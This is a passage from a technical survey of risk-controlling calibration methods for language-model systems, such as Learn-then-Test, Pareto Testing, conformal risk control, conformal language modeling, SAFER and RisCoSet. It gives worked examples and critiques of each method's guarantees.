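Pareto Testing's gain over split fixed sequence testing is large for film reviews and negligible for duplicate questions. At a 2.5% limit, graph testing was slightly ahead of Pareto Testing on two of the four tasks, but the margins were too small to mean much over ten splits. When the limit was on computation instead and the goal was to preserve accuracy, all three methods gave similar results. Pareto Testing therefore seems most useful when many settings carry about the same risk but differ widely in how much computation they need.

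An uncorrected method picked the setting that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the calibration data. It exceeded the limit more than the permitted 10% of the time and saved only a little more computation than Pareto Testing.

In another experiment, they limited both the average loss and the loss within each class of a three-class task, MNLI. They converted each class's average loss into an average over all examples by giving every example from the other classes a loss of α, the per-class limit. The new average is at most α exactly when the average within the class is. For a rare class, almost every loss then equals α, so the new average is close to the limit and even a safe setting is hard to certify. With the per-class limit fixed at 15%, a strict limit on the average loss determined which settings passed. As they relaxed that limit, the loss on the worst class became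 the deciding factor.

The search for undominated settings doesn't have to cover the whole grid. On the news task, an off-the-shelf optimizer gave reasonable results after evaluating only 50 settings, although the full grid did better at some limits. Quach and colleagues later used Pareto Testing to choose the three thresholds of their answer-sampling procedure for language models.

### Testing in rounds

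Pareto Testing still evaluates each remaining candidate on the whole testing part. This can be expensive when the candidates are language model prompts and the provider charges by the word. Matteo Zecchin and colleagues introduced adaptive Learn-then-Test in 2024 to use fewer evaluations on poor candidates.

Their method runs a separate betting test for each candidate. The bettor's capital over time is an e-process, which means that it gives a valid e-value whenever the user stops. Farzaneh and Simeone describe what happens in each round:

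1. A selection rule picks one or more candidates to test.
2. The user grades their outputs on new examples.
3. The capital of each tested candidate rises or falls with its new losses. The capital of the other candidates stays the same.
4. The reciprocal of the highest capital a candidate has reached so far serves as its p-value, and the usual correction for testing many settings determines which candidates pass.
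5. The procedure stops once it has certified as many candidates as the user wants, or after a maximum number of rounds.

A simple selection rule usually tests the uncertified candidate with the most capital and occasionally picks one at random. The random picks let the rule return to good candidates whose early results were poor. Using past results to choose what to test would invalidate ordinary p-values, but these tests remain valid because an unsafe candidate's capital isn't expected to grow on the next example, however the rule chose that candidate.

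Suppose the company compares 100 prompts with a 20% error limit and δ = 0.10. If it divides δ equally among them, a prompt's capital must reach 1,000 for the prompt to pass. With the best constant stake, the capital of a prompt that is wrong 10% of the time typically grows by about 3.7% per example, so it needs about 190 examples. Testing all 100 prompts that long would take 19,000 runs of the model. An adaptive rule that soon began testing mostly this prompt would need far fewer, though it could use some extra runs on prompts that did well early by chance.

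The guarantee is the same as for ordinary Learn-then-Test if the user applies a correction that controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying even one unsafe setting. Farzaneh and Simeone also allow a weaker criterion, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe settings among those certified.

### Testing along a reliability graph

A company may have a good idea of which prompts are more reliable before it grades anything. For example, longer and more detailed instructions often work better. Farzaneh and Simeone's reliability-graph testing extends Pareto Testing by using such expectations. It combines them with comparisons on the optimization data to arrange the undominated settings in levels, from those expected to be most reliable to those expected to be least, and draws arrows from one level to the next. Testing starts at the top. If a setting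 fails, the procedure skips everything below it in the graph but continues along other branches, whereas fixed sequence testing would stop.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 100 prompts that asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. They wanted the shortest prompt that kept the error rate within 20%, since shorter prompts take less computation. GPT-4 Turbo, a larger model, judged which prompt in each pair was more likely to produce a correct answer. The optimization and testing parts had 1,000 reviews each. Over 100 random splits, reliability-graph testing consistently certified shorter prompts than Pareto Testing or ordinary Learn-then-Test, and all three kept the false discovery rate below the 10% target.

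The graph method controls only the false discovery rate, which doesn't suit a company that will deploy a single prompt. Suppose the procedure always certified 20 prompts, exactly one of them unsafe. The false discovery rate would be 5%, well within the target. But if the unsafe prompt were always the shortest, a company that chose the shortest certified prompt would deploy it every time. This is a realistic worry because the method assumes that shorter prompts tend to be less reliable. The weaker criterion may also explain part of the gain, since the fixed sequence test in Pareto Testing controls the stricter family-wise error rate.

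### A chain of thresholds

Some systems apply several filters to an answer one after another. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds for these filters. Each filter has a score, such as the estimated harmfulness of the answer, and the first score above its threshold determines the response, such as a refusal or an added warning. If no score exceeds its threshold, the user sees the original answer.

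Each response has a loss, and the user limits the average loss that each filter may cause. MultiRisk sets the thresholds in order, making each filter as strict as its limit allows. To allow for the next, unseen example, it adds one more loss, the highest possible, to the calibration data. Later filters need a further adjustment because a looser first filter lets more answers through to the second and so raises the second filter's loss. When MultiRisk sets the second threshold, it therefore assumes a slightly looser first threshold than the one it will use.

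As in conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. MultiRisk keeps each expected cost within its budget in this average sense, but has no δ to limit how often a particular calibration set produces thresholds that exceed a budget. In return, it needs no correction for testing many settings, and under further conditions on the scores and costs, only a small part of each budget, proportional to 1/n, goes unused.

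Pareto Testing offers no advantage here. Loosening a filter reduces that filter's cost but lets more answers through to the rest of the chain. Joshi and colleagues point out that every combination of thresholds therefore lies on the Pareto frontier, so none can be discarded.

MultiRisk was tested on answers from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, with 500 calibration and 500 test questions. Another model, Llama Guard 3, supplied two harmfulness scores, one for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and one for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which is high when the answering model gave its own answer a low probability. If any score exceeded its threshold, the system gave a fixed refusal, which was penalized for its unhelpfulness as rated by a reward model.

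The budgets therefore limit the losses from refusals, but not how harmful the answers that users see are. A provider that wanted at most 1% of shown answers to be harmful would have to define a different risk.

MultiRisk kept all three costs, averaged over ten splits, close to their budgets, which ranged from 10% to 50% of the highest cost. The answers it let through had lower total unhelpfulness than those let through by any of three versions of Learn-then-Test. This total falls whenever the system shows fewer answers, so MultiRisk's lower total is partly due to its using more of its refusal budgets. The comparison also favours MultiRisk because Joshi and colleagues ran Learn-then-Test with the simplest correction, which divides δ equally among the settings. A version of MultiRisk without the safety adjustments performed almost identically in this experiment, but it has no guarantee, and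 its costs can exceed the budgets by any amount in unfavourable cases.

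## How it compares with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also uses graded examples to choose a threshold, but it keeps the risk at or below α only on average over calibration sets, so its guarantee has no failure probability δ. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. For a monotone loss, the method is simpler than Learn-then-Test and needs fewer graded examples. The selective error is not monotone, and three papers from 2026 try to extend the average guarantee to non-monotone losses.

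### The threshold formula

Suppose the company limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals, so the loss on a given question never rises.

For any loss that is at most B and never rises with λ, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

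The extra B counts the next, ungraded question as having the largest possible loss. With 1,000 graded questions and a 10% limit, the threshold may let through at most 99 wrong answers. If no threshold passes, the method uses the strictest one, which must keep every loss at or below α, as declining every question does.

The guarantee is E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, where the expectation is over both the calibration set and the new question. If the company had graded the new question too, it could find λ′, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. The questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The company can't compute λ′ without that grade, but λ̂ is never below λ′, because the formula for λ̂ uses the largest possible value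 for the missing loss. The proof uses monotonicity only in its last step, where the new question's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ′ because the loss never rises with λ.

The method wastes little of the limit. If the losses are independent and non-negative and have no jumps at predictable thresholds, the average risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas for Learn-then-Test it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For right-or-wrong losses and a 10% limit, the two methods allow these numbers of errors:

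| Graded questions | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-Test, δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 961 |

The last column assumes the exact binomial test and fixed sequence testing from the strictest threshold down, so that δ need not be divided.

### What the owner of one system learns

A company that calibrates once and keeps its threshold relies on a single calibration set. With Learn-then-Test, at most a fraction δ of such sets lead to a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. Conformal risk control limits only the average risk across calibration sets, so low risks from some sets can offset high risks from others, and about half of all sets may produce a risk above the limit.

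An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows the size of this spread. It used 2,500 calibration questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The loss was one minus the best word overlap between a candidate answer and a reference answer, and the risk limit was 0.30. Over 1,000 random splits, the risk averaged 0.2996 with a standard deviation of 0.015. If the risks were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the splits exceeded the limit, and about one in forty exceeded it by 0.03 or more. Some of the spread comes from measuring the risk on only 1,110 test questions.

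Neither guarantee implies the other. If conformal risk control keeps the average risk at or below 10%, up to half of calibration sets could still give a risk of 20% or higher, which is a weak assurance for a company with only one calibration set. Learn-then-Test limits how often the risk exceeds α, but not by how much. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the average risk could in principle reach 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%.

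The average guarantee suits a provider that recalibrates every week on fresh data and cares about the total number of wrong answers over several years, since good and bad weeks offset each other. It is also easier to explain, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, because the user chooses only one number.

### Why the selective error breaks the argument

Ten invented questions show how the selective error, which can rise with the threshold, differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly. In order of falling confidence, the system's second, seventh and tenth answers are wrong and the others are right. As the company raises the threshold, the two error rates change as follows:

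| Answers shown | Wrong answers | Selective error | Wrong answers as a share of all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The share of all questions only falls, while the selective error goes up and down.

The company can't limit the last column instead, because that rate can be low even when many of the answers users see are wrong. A system that answers a fifth of all questions and gets half of those answers wrong has a rate of only 10% in that column.

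Conformal risk control needs an average loss, but the selective error is a ratio. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) therefore uses a loss of 0 for a right answer, α for a refusal and 1 for a wrong answer. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. However, raising the threshold past a right answer increases the loss on that question from 0 to α. The last step of the proof then fails, because the cautious λ̂ may have a higher loss than λ′.

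*Conformal Risk Control* gives an example in which the method fails to control the risk because the loss is not monotone in the threshold. At every threshold except the strictest, the loss is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The method picks the lowest threshold whose average loss on the calibration data is small enough, and with enough thresholds, one is almost certain to pass by chance. The true risk at that threshold is still p, which can be close to 1.

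*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows when the failure occurs. If each of m thresholds passes by luck with probability q, the expected loss is p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ). For p = 20%, a 10% limit and 100 calibration examples, q is about 0.23%. The expected loss is then about 4% with 100 thresholds and 18% with 1,000. Doubling the calibration set to 200 brings the loss with 1,000 thresholds below 1%. Real thresholds are less dangerous, because neighbouring ones share most of their answers.

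Replacing each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one makes it monotone and restores the guarantee, but the result is useless for the selective error. A strict enough threshold declines any right answer, so the loss on each right answer becomes α at every threshold. The formula requires an average loss below α, which is now impossible, so the system declines everything. Making the average loss monotone in the same way, instead of each example's loss, is less drastic, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that this works in the limit of infinite data.

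### How far one example moves the threshold

Angelopoulos's February 2026 paper replaces the monotonicity assumption with a stability assumption. It compares the threshold chosen from n examples with the one chosen from all n + 1. If leaving an example out raises the average loss on that example by at most β, and the threshold chosen from all n + 1 examples keeps the risk below α − β, then the threshold chosen from n examples keeps it below α. For a monotone loss, β is zero, and this gives the original guarantee.

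For the selective loss, Angelopoulos proves that

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

is enough. To find K, sort the answers by confidence and count how many places the chosen threshold moves when one example is removed, taking the example that moves it furthest. With α = 10%, n = 1,000 and an average K of 3, β is about 0.005.

K is small if the observed error rate crosses the limit steeply as the threshold changes. If the rate stays near the limit over a wide range of thresholds, a single example can move the chosen threshold a long way. The user doesn't know E[K], so Angelopoulos estimates β by the bootstrap, resampling the calibration set with replacement many times and averaging the results. This estimate has no finite-sample guarantee.

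He tried the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among the images that the classifier labels. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with uncorrected conformal risk control and slightly above 90% with the corrected version. Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.1 was much more conservative, and its results varied more. It was more conservative partly because it provides a high-probability guarantee, which the other two methods don't offer.

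Angelopoulos adds β directly to the limit on the selective error, but Wang and colleagues point out that a slack of β in the average loss becomes β/r in the selective error, where r is the share of questions answered. If the system answers 20% of questions, even a β of 0.006 allows the selective error to exceed its limit by up to three percentage points.

### The cost of a finite grid

In April 2026, Aldirawi and colleagues gave a bound that needs no estimate of stability. If the user chooses among m settings fixed in advance, the examples are independent, the losses lie between 0 and B, and the strictest setting has a risk of at most α, then the expected loss is at most α + D, where

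D = B √(ln(2m) / (2n)) + B / (2 √(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 settings and a loss of at most 1, D is 0.056 with 1,000 examples and 0.018 with 10,000. Using 200 settings with 1,000 examples raises D only to 0.061. To keep the expected loss below α, the user runs the method at α − D, and the strictest setting must then also meet this lower limit.

An excess of order √(ln m / n) is provably unavoidable for this selection rule, though other rules might do better. Without monotonicity, the rule therefore loses the fast 1/n rate of conformal risk control.

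For right-or-wrong losses, Learn-then-Test can give the same average guarantee and be less strict. With 1,000 examples, 100 settings and a 10% limit, the corrected method accepts a setting with at most 42 errors. Suppose the user instead runs Learn-then-Test with a 9% limit and δ = 1%, divided equally among the settings. The average risk is then at most 0.99 × 9% + 1%, or 9.9%, and a setting may have up to 57 errors. The difference arises because D comes from Hoeffding's inequality, while the test uses the exact binomial distribution. (Aldirawi and colleagues also derive a version that takes the variance into account, which should narrow the gap.)

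The condition on the strictest setting is hard to meet for the selective error, because declining every question gives a loss of exactly α, which is above α − D. The user needs a threshold at which the share of questions answered, multiplied by the gap between α and the selective error, is at least D. With 1,000 examples, 100 thresholds and a 10% limit, even a threshold that produced no wrong answers would have to answer at least 56% of questions.

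In an object-detection experiment with 2,500 calibration images and a risk limit of 0.33, uncorrected conformal risk control exceeded the limit in about 48% of 3,000 random splits. Angelopoulos's bootstrap correction exceeded it in 45%, and the grid correction in about 1%. The grid correction lowers the target to about 0.29, but even the strictest setting had an estimated risk of 0.32, so the exact guarantee probably doesn't cover this experiment.

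### A counterexample and a safe starting point

The rule discussed earlier, which keeps the number of wrong answers at least one below the limit, seemed to avoid these drawbacks. It is slightly stricter than conformal risk control with Angelopoulos's selective loss, which requires a gap of only 1 − α. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) proposed the rule and stated a theorem that the selective error, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α if the examples are exchangeable.

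Wang and colleagues, an overlapping group, disproved this in 2026. In their counterexample, the most confident tenth of the answers are right, the next tenth are wrong, the next four tenths are right, and the rest are wrong. Showing only the first group gives a selective error of 0%. Adding the second raises it to 50%, adding the third lowers it to 17%, and showing everything brings it back to 50%. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% limit, the average selective error is 20.8%, calculated exactly over all 3,276 possible combinations of group sizes. If the published formula is read literally, it can place the threshold at the next calibration score, and the average is 25.0%.

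The rule fails here because calibration sets with unusually few answers from the second group pass most easily. In those sets, the threshold can extend into the last group, where every additional answer is wrong. The overshoot is only 0.8 percentage points, but that is enough to refute the theorem. On three question-answering benchmarks, the rule's observed error exceeded the limit in 21 of 60 combinations of model, benchmark and limit, mostly by small amounts.

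Their replacement starts from a threshold that is known to be safe. One part of the data certifies this starting threshold and a lower bound η on its margin, the share of questions answered times the gap between α and the selective error. A second part with n examples then looks for a more permissive threshold, but only among the next h answers in order of confidence. Apart from a small correction, h must satisfy

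(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η.

The new question falls among these h extra answers with probability at most h/(n + 1), and the margin covers the added risk even if all of them are wrong. With a margin of 0.08, a 20% limit and 2,738 examples, the search may extend by about 280 answers.

The guarantee combines a high-probability bound with a bound on the average. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for certification, the selective error is at most α on average over the second part of the data. The error at the particular threshold the company ends up with may exceed α.

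### The direct comparison

Wang and colleagues also ran Learn-then-Test, with 20 candidate thresholds, exact binomial tests and δ = 0.05 divided equally among them. They used four Qwen models on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TriviaQA (trivia), with five limits from 5% to 30% and 100 random splits. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, with the same number of graded questions for both methods, some of the results were:

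| Benchmark and limit | Stability-compensated: answered | Wrong | Learn-then-Test: answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 20% | 77.52% | 7.76% | 99.91% | 15.98% |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | 99.86% | 4.68% | 99.63% | 4.55% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 38.96% | 10.35% | 57.66% | 16.93% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 0% | – | 29.17% | 7.60% |

Learn-then-Test answered more questions than conformal risk control in 51 of the 60 combinations, the same number in three and fewer in six. In the three ties, neither method answered any questions. The six combinations where Learn-then-Test answered fewer were all on ARC-Challenge, and the difference was at most 0.25 percentage points. The 51, three and six did not change when Learn-then-Test used only the second part of the data, which on CommonsenseQA meant 2,738 graded questions instead of 6,572.

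Much of the gap comes from the new method's starting threshold, which in the main experiments was the one with the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues instead used the most permissive certified threshold, the method answered 99.97% of the CommonsenseQA questions at the 20% limit, about as many as Learn-then-Test, but it still needed the extra graded questions. They write that their experiments do not establish an operational advantage over Learn-then-Test when both methods give the same guarantee, and that Learn-then-Test may be preferable for a fixed deployment.

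### Choosing a method

If the company deploys one threshold and is accountable for its error rate, it needs the high-probability guarantee, which Learn-then-Test provides for any shape of loss. If a guarantee on the average over many recalibrations is enough, conformal risk control is the better method for a single setting with a monotone loss. It can also handle several risks at once by taking the strictest of their thresholds, but only if every risk falls as the threshold rises. A company that limits both wrong answers and refusals can't use it this way, because a stricter threshold causes more refusals.

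There is little reason to replace Learn-then-Test with the 2026 extensions for the selective error. The stability correction is the most promising of them when the error rate crosses the limit steeply, if the user accepts a bootstrap estimate without a proof.

The number of graded questions matters most when the limit is strict. For a monotone right-or-wrong loss, conformal risk control needs at least 9 examples to return a threshold at a 10% limit and 99 at a 1% limit, while Learn-then-Test needs 299 for a 1% limit at δ = 5%. With 150 graded questions, a company could meet a 1% limit only with conformal risk control, which guarantees the limit only on average, and only with a threshold that lets through no errors on those questions. A threshold with a true error rate of 1% would let through no errors on 150 questions 22% of the time.

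## Sampling a set of answers that contains a good one

If a system draws only one answer and that answer is wrong, it has no other answer to show, even if the model would have got it right on a second try. The system can instead draw several answers and show a set that contains an acceptable one with high probability. Conformal prediction builds such a set for a classifier by scoring every possible class, but nobody can score every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 pieces, and many of them may be acceptable answers to the same question.

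Conformal Language Modeling, by Quach and colleagues, therefore calibrates the procedure that draws the answers. It treats the model as a black box that can produce different answers to the same prompt and provide the probability of each.

### How the sampler works

The sampler has three thresholds and a cap on the number of draws. For each prompt, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a new answer from the model.
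2. Discard the answer if its quality score is below λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached λ₃.

The sampler also stops when it reaches the cap, and discarded answers count towards it. The quality score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length. Similarity is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Quach and colleagues tried three measures of confidence in the whole set: the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

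Suppose a user asks which river flows through Vienna. The similarity threshold is 0.7, the quality threshold is 0.1, and the sampler stops when the quality scores in the set add up to 1. An invented run might look like this:

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Result | Sum of scores in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the Rhine | 0.30 | added | 0.30 |
| 2 | the Rhine river | 0.25 | discarded, similarity 0.8 | 0.30 |
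| 3 | Mozart | 0.05 | discarded, poor quality | 0.30 |
| 4 | the Danube | 0.45 | added | 0.75 |
| 5 | the Inn | 0.28 | added, sampler stops | 1.03 |

The user sees three rivers, one of which is right.

### Loss, guarantee and choice of thresholds

An admission function decides whether a generated answer counts as acceptable, for example by comparing it with a reference answer. The loss, as before, is 1 when the final set contains no acceptable answer, so the risk R(λ) is the share of prompts on which the whole set fails. With C(X) for the set that the certified thresholds produce on a new prompt X, the guarantee is

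P( P(C(X) contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The risk need not be monotone in the two discarding thresholds, which is one reason to use Learn-then-Test. A stricter quality threshold may discard the only good answer. But it also makes the sum of scores grow more slowly, so the sampler keeps drawing answers for longer and may find a good one it would otherwise have missed.

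Quach and colleagues test combinations of thresholds by Pareto Testing, and several usually pass. From these they choose the one with the lowest value, on the calibration data, of

0.5 × (average set size) + 0.5 × (average share of excess draws).

Excess draws are those the sampler makes after it has drawn an acceptable answer. In the Vienna example, the first acceptable answer comes at draw 4 of 5, so the excess share is 20%. The formula as written gives set size and excess share equal weight, but it mostly rewards small sets because the set size can reach 20 while the excess share can't exceed 1.

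### Three experiments with older models

The experiments covered three tasks, with a cap of 20 draws and δ = 0.05:

| Task | Model | When an answer counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | an image encoder with GPT-2 small | a labelling model assigns it the same 14 medical labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
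| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation |

Each of 100 trials randomly split the prompts, using 10% to find the Pareto frontier, 20% to run the tests, and the remaining 70% to measure the results. The 20% used for testing came to about 1,500 to 3,100 prompts, depending on the task.

The average loss was often close to the limit and never above it. This agrees with the theory, but the average doesn't show how many trials exceeded the limit, which is what δ restricts.

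On trivia questions, stopping by the highest score or by the sum of scores gave sets less than half as large as those from a fixed number of draws, averaged over the limits tried. This size advantage mostly disappeared for X-ray reports and summaries. Stopping by the highest score generally wasted the fewest draws.

One of the printed examples shows how hard the sampler sometimes has to work. For a news story about boat wreckage on the Oregon coast, it made 19 draws and discarded 11 of them as redundant. Of the eight summaries left in the set, only the last counted as acceptable. (The first of the eight has practically the same meaning, so the automatic grading accounts for some of the difficulty.)

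The reported set sizes and achievable limits are out of date. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-13B from early 2023, and a current model would need far fewer draws on the same trivia questions.

Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a newer but still small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*. The task was to work out where one object lies relative to another from a chain of clues. The model translated the clues into a logic program, and a separate solver ran it. On problems with one to five steps, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than with a single draw, for example 80% instead of 45% on one-step problems. On 15-step problems, which were longer than any in the calibration set, accuracy was close to zero.

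The gain Kaur and colleagues reported is weak evidence that the calibration helps, because they compared many draws with one, and extra sampling alone could explain much of the difference. Their admission function also checked only whether the solver could parse the program, so the guarantee covered valid syntax and not correct answers.

### What the cap puts out of reach

If none of the permitted draws is acceptable, no choice of thresholds can put an acceptable answer in the set. Suppose each draw has a 60% chance of being acceptable on half of a company's prompts and a 5% chance on the other half. Twenty draws almost always include an acceptable answer for the easy prompts, but they include none for about 36% (0.95²⁰) of the hard ones. The system therefore fails on about 18% of all prompts, even if it keeps every draw.

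| Draws per prompt | Prompts without an acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 32 | 9.7% |
| 77 | 0.96% |

The average success rate of 32.5% per draw does not show this. If every prompt had that rate, six draws would be enough for a 10% limit, but with the mixture, the company needs 32. If the model could never answer some of the prompts, no number of draws could bring the failure rate below their share.

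Quach and colleagues point out that the useful limits lie between the miss rate at the cap (here 18%) and the miss rate with one draw (67.5%). A limit just above the lower end is still hard to certify, because the test needs some margin. With 1,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, the company could certify a 20% limit only about half the time.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the miss rate at the cap the minimum achievable risk level. They estimate it as the number of calibration prompts without an acceptable draw, divided by n + 1, and offer a guarantee whenever the user's limit is at least as high as this estimate. They call their approach learn-then-test, but they set the threshold with the rule from conformal risk control, so the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

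The difference matters most when the requested limit is near the lowest achievable miss rate. Suppose the company in the example asks for a 17% limit, which is impossible with 20 draws. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the limit would look achievable by chance about one time in five, and the company would then deploy a system that misses on at least 18% of prompts. The average guarantee still holds only if the other four cases, in which the company deploys nothing, count as error-free. Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.05 would make the same mistake about one time in a hundred.

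*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) instead limits its guarantee to new prompts whose sampled answers include a match, and it computes the threshold only from calibration prompts that meet the same condition. This avoids the floor, but a user can't tell from a new set of answers whether the guarantee applies.

### Certifying the number of draws

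*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) splits the problem into two stages. The first stage calibrates only the number of draws, s. For each s up to a cap, it counts the calibration questions on which the first s answers include no acceptable one, and computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true miss rate. It then picks the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If no s qualifies, the system abstains.

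The published proof treats s as fixed, although the procedure searches over many values. The result is still correct because extra draws can't increase the miss rate. Since the miss rate is monotone, the search needs no correction, as with risk-controlling prediction sets.

TRON, an earlier method, excluded questions from calibration if none of the sampled answers was acceptable. When the test data included such questions, its miss rate with OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA exceeded the 3% limit, at over 6%. SAFER counts these questions as failures and stayed within the limit.

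How much extra draws help depends on the data. On CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages, the share of questions for which Qwen2.5-7B produced no acceptable answer fell from 37.2% with one draw to about 22.3% with 19, and by then it had almost stopped falling. With this model and grading rule, even many more draws would probably not bring the share down to a limit of 20%.

The second stage removes doubtful answers from the set. SAFER takes the calibration questions that have an acceptable answer among their first s draws and uses conformal risk control to set an uncertainty threshold. The second limit, β, caps the chance that this filter removes every acceptable answer from a set that had at least one.

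### Whether SAFER's joint bound follows

If the sampling stage misses on at most a share α of questions, and the filter spoils at most a share β of the rest, the system as a whole fails on at most

α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the joint bound is 14.5%. Wang and colleagues state that the failure rate stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. The arithmetic is right, but the probability doesn't follow, because conformal risk control keeps the filter's error at or below β only on average. The error may exceed β for about half of calibration sets. If the sampling stage's error were at its limit, the total would then exceed the joint bound for about half of them too, whatever the value of δ.

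Another, smaller gap is that the filter reuses the questions that determined the number of draws, while its proof assumes that number was fixed in advance.

The results are consistent with this objection. Wang and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the failure rate over random splits, with δ = 0.05. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes a normal distribution:

| Benchmark and model | Joint bound | Mean failure rate | Standard deviation | Splits above the bound |
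|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5% | 13.2% | 1.6 points | about 21% |
| TriviaQA, OpenChat-3.5 | 14.5% | 13.8% | 1.6 points | about 31% |
| CoQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 31.5% | 1.8 points | about 28% |
| CoQA, GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 39.0% | 11.2 points | about 22% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that all four means are below the bound, but a guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of calibration sets to produce a failure rate above it. Part of the spread comes from measuring the failure rate on limited test sets (1,000 questions for TriviaQA). That noise accounts for perhaps half the variance in the first row, and the share above the bound would still be more than 5% without it. The spread for GPT-4o-mini is very large, probably because its uncertainty score is based on how often an answer recurs among a few draws. Such a score takes only a few values, so a small change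 in the calibration set can move the threshold a long way.

A user could easily close this gap by calibrating the filter on separate questions with an exact binomial test and giving each stage half of δ. A simpler option is to treat the number of draws and the filter threshold as one setting with two parameters, and to test directly whether the final set contains an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues do something close to this.

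The filter also weakens the guarantee more than it may appear to. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, at β = 10%, it reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5 but raised the permitted failure rate from 5% to 14.5%.

### Programs with gaps

RisCoSet, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), returns a set of answers as a single program with parts removed, rather than as a list. The set contains every program that someone could write by filling the gaps. RisCoSet certifies that for at least a fraction 1 − α of tasks, at least one of these programs is correct.

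RisCoSet represents a program as a tree whose nodes are its statements, expressions and names. Every node has an uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A solver removes as few nodes as possible so that the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes is at most the setting λ. If it removes a node, it must also remove everything below it, and by default it may remove only one branch.

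At λ = 0 the whole program is removed, and an empty program can always be completed to a correct one. Fixed sequence testing therefore starts near zero and raises λ until a hypothesis test fails. The loss is 1 if the remaining code cannot be completed to any of the known correct programs. Since most tasks have many correct solutions, Xu and colleagues draw 20 extra programs for each calibration task and run test cases to find more correct ones.

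An earlier method required the code that remains at a smaller budget to be part of the code that remains at a larger one, which made the risk monotone. Learn-then-Test doesn't need this condition, so the solver can cut a different branch at each budget.

Xu and colleagues tested RisCoSet with three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters on short Python tasks. At a 15% limit, it removed 24.5% less code on the MBPP benchmark and 20.3% less on APPS than the best competing method. The share of tasks with a correct completion stayed above the target on average.

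At a 10% limit on MBPP, RisCoSet still removed 82% of the nodes on average. A programmer would receive less than a fifth of the program, with the assurance that this fragment belongs to some correct solution in nine tasks out of ten. The fragment might be little more than the function's name and first lines.

Part of the loss is avoidable, because Xu and colleagues multiply the binomial p-value by e, which is unnecessary when each result is simply right or wrong. With 250 calibration tasks, a 10% limit and δ = 0.10, the extra factor lowers the number of failures a single test permits from 18 to 16.

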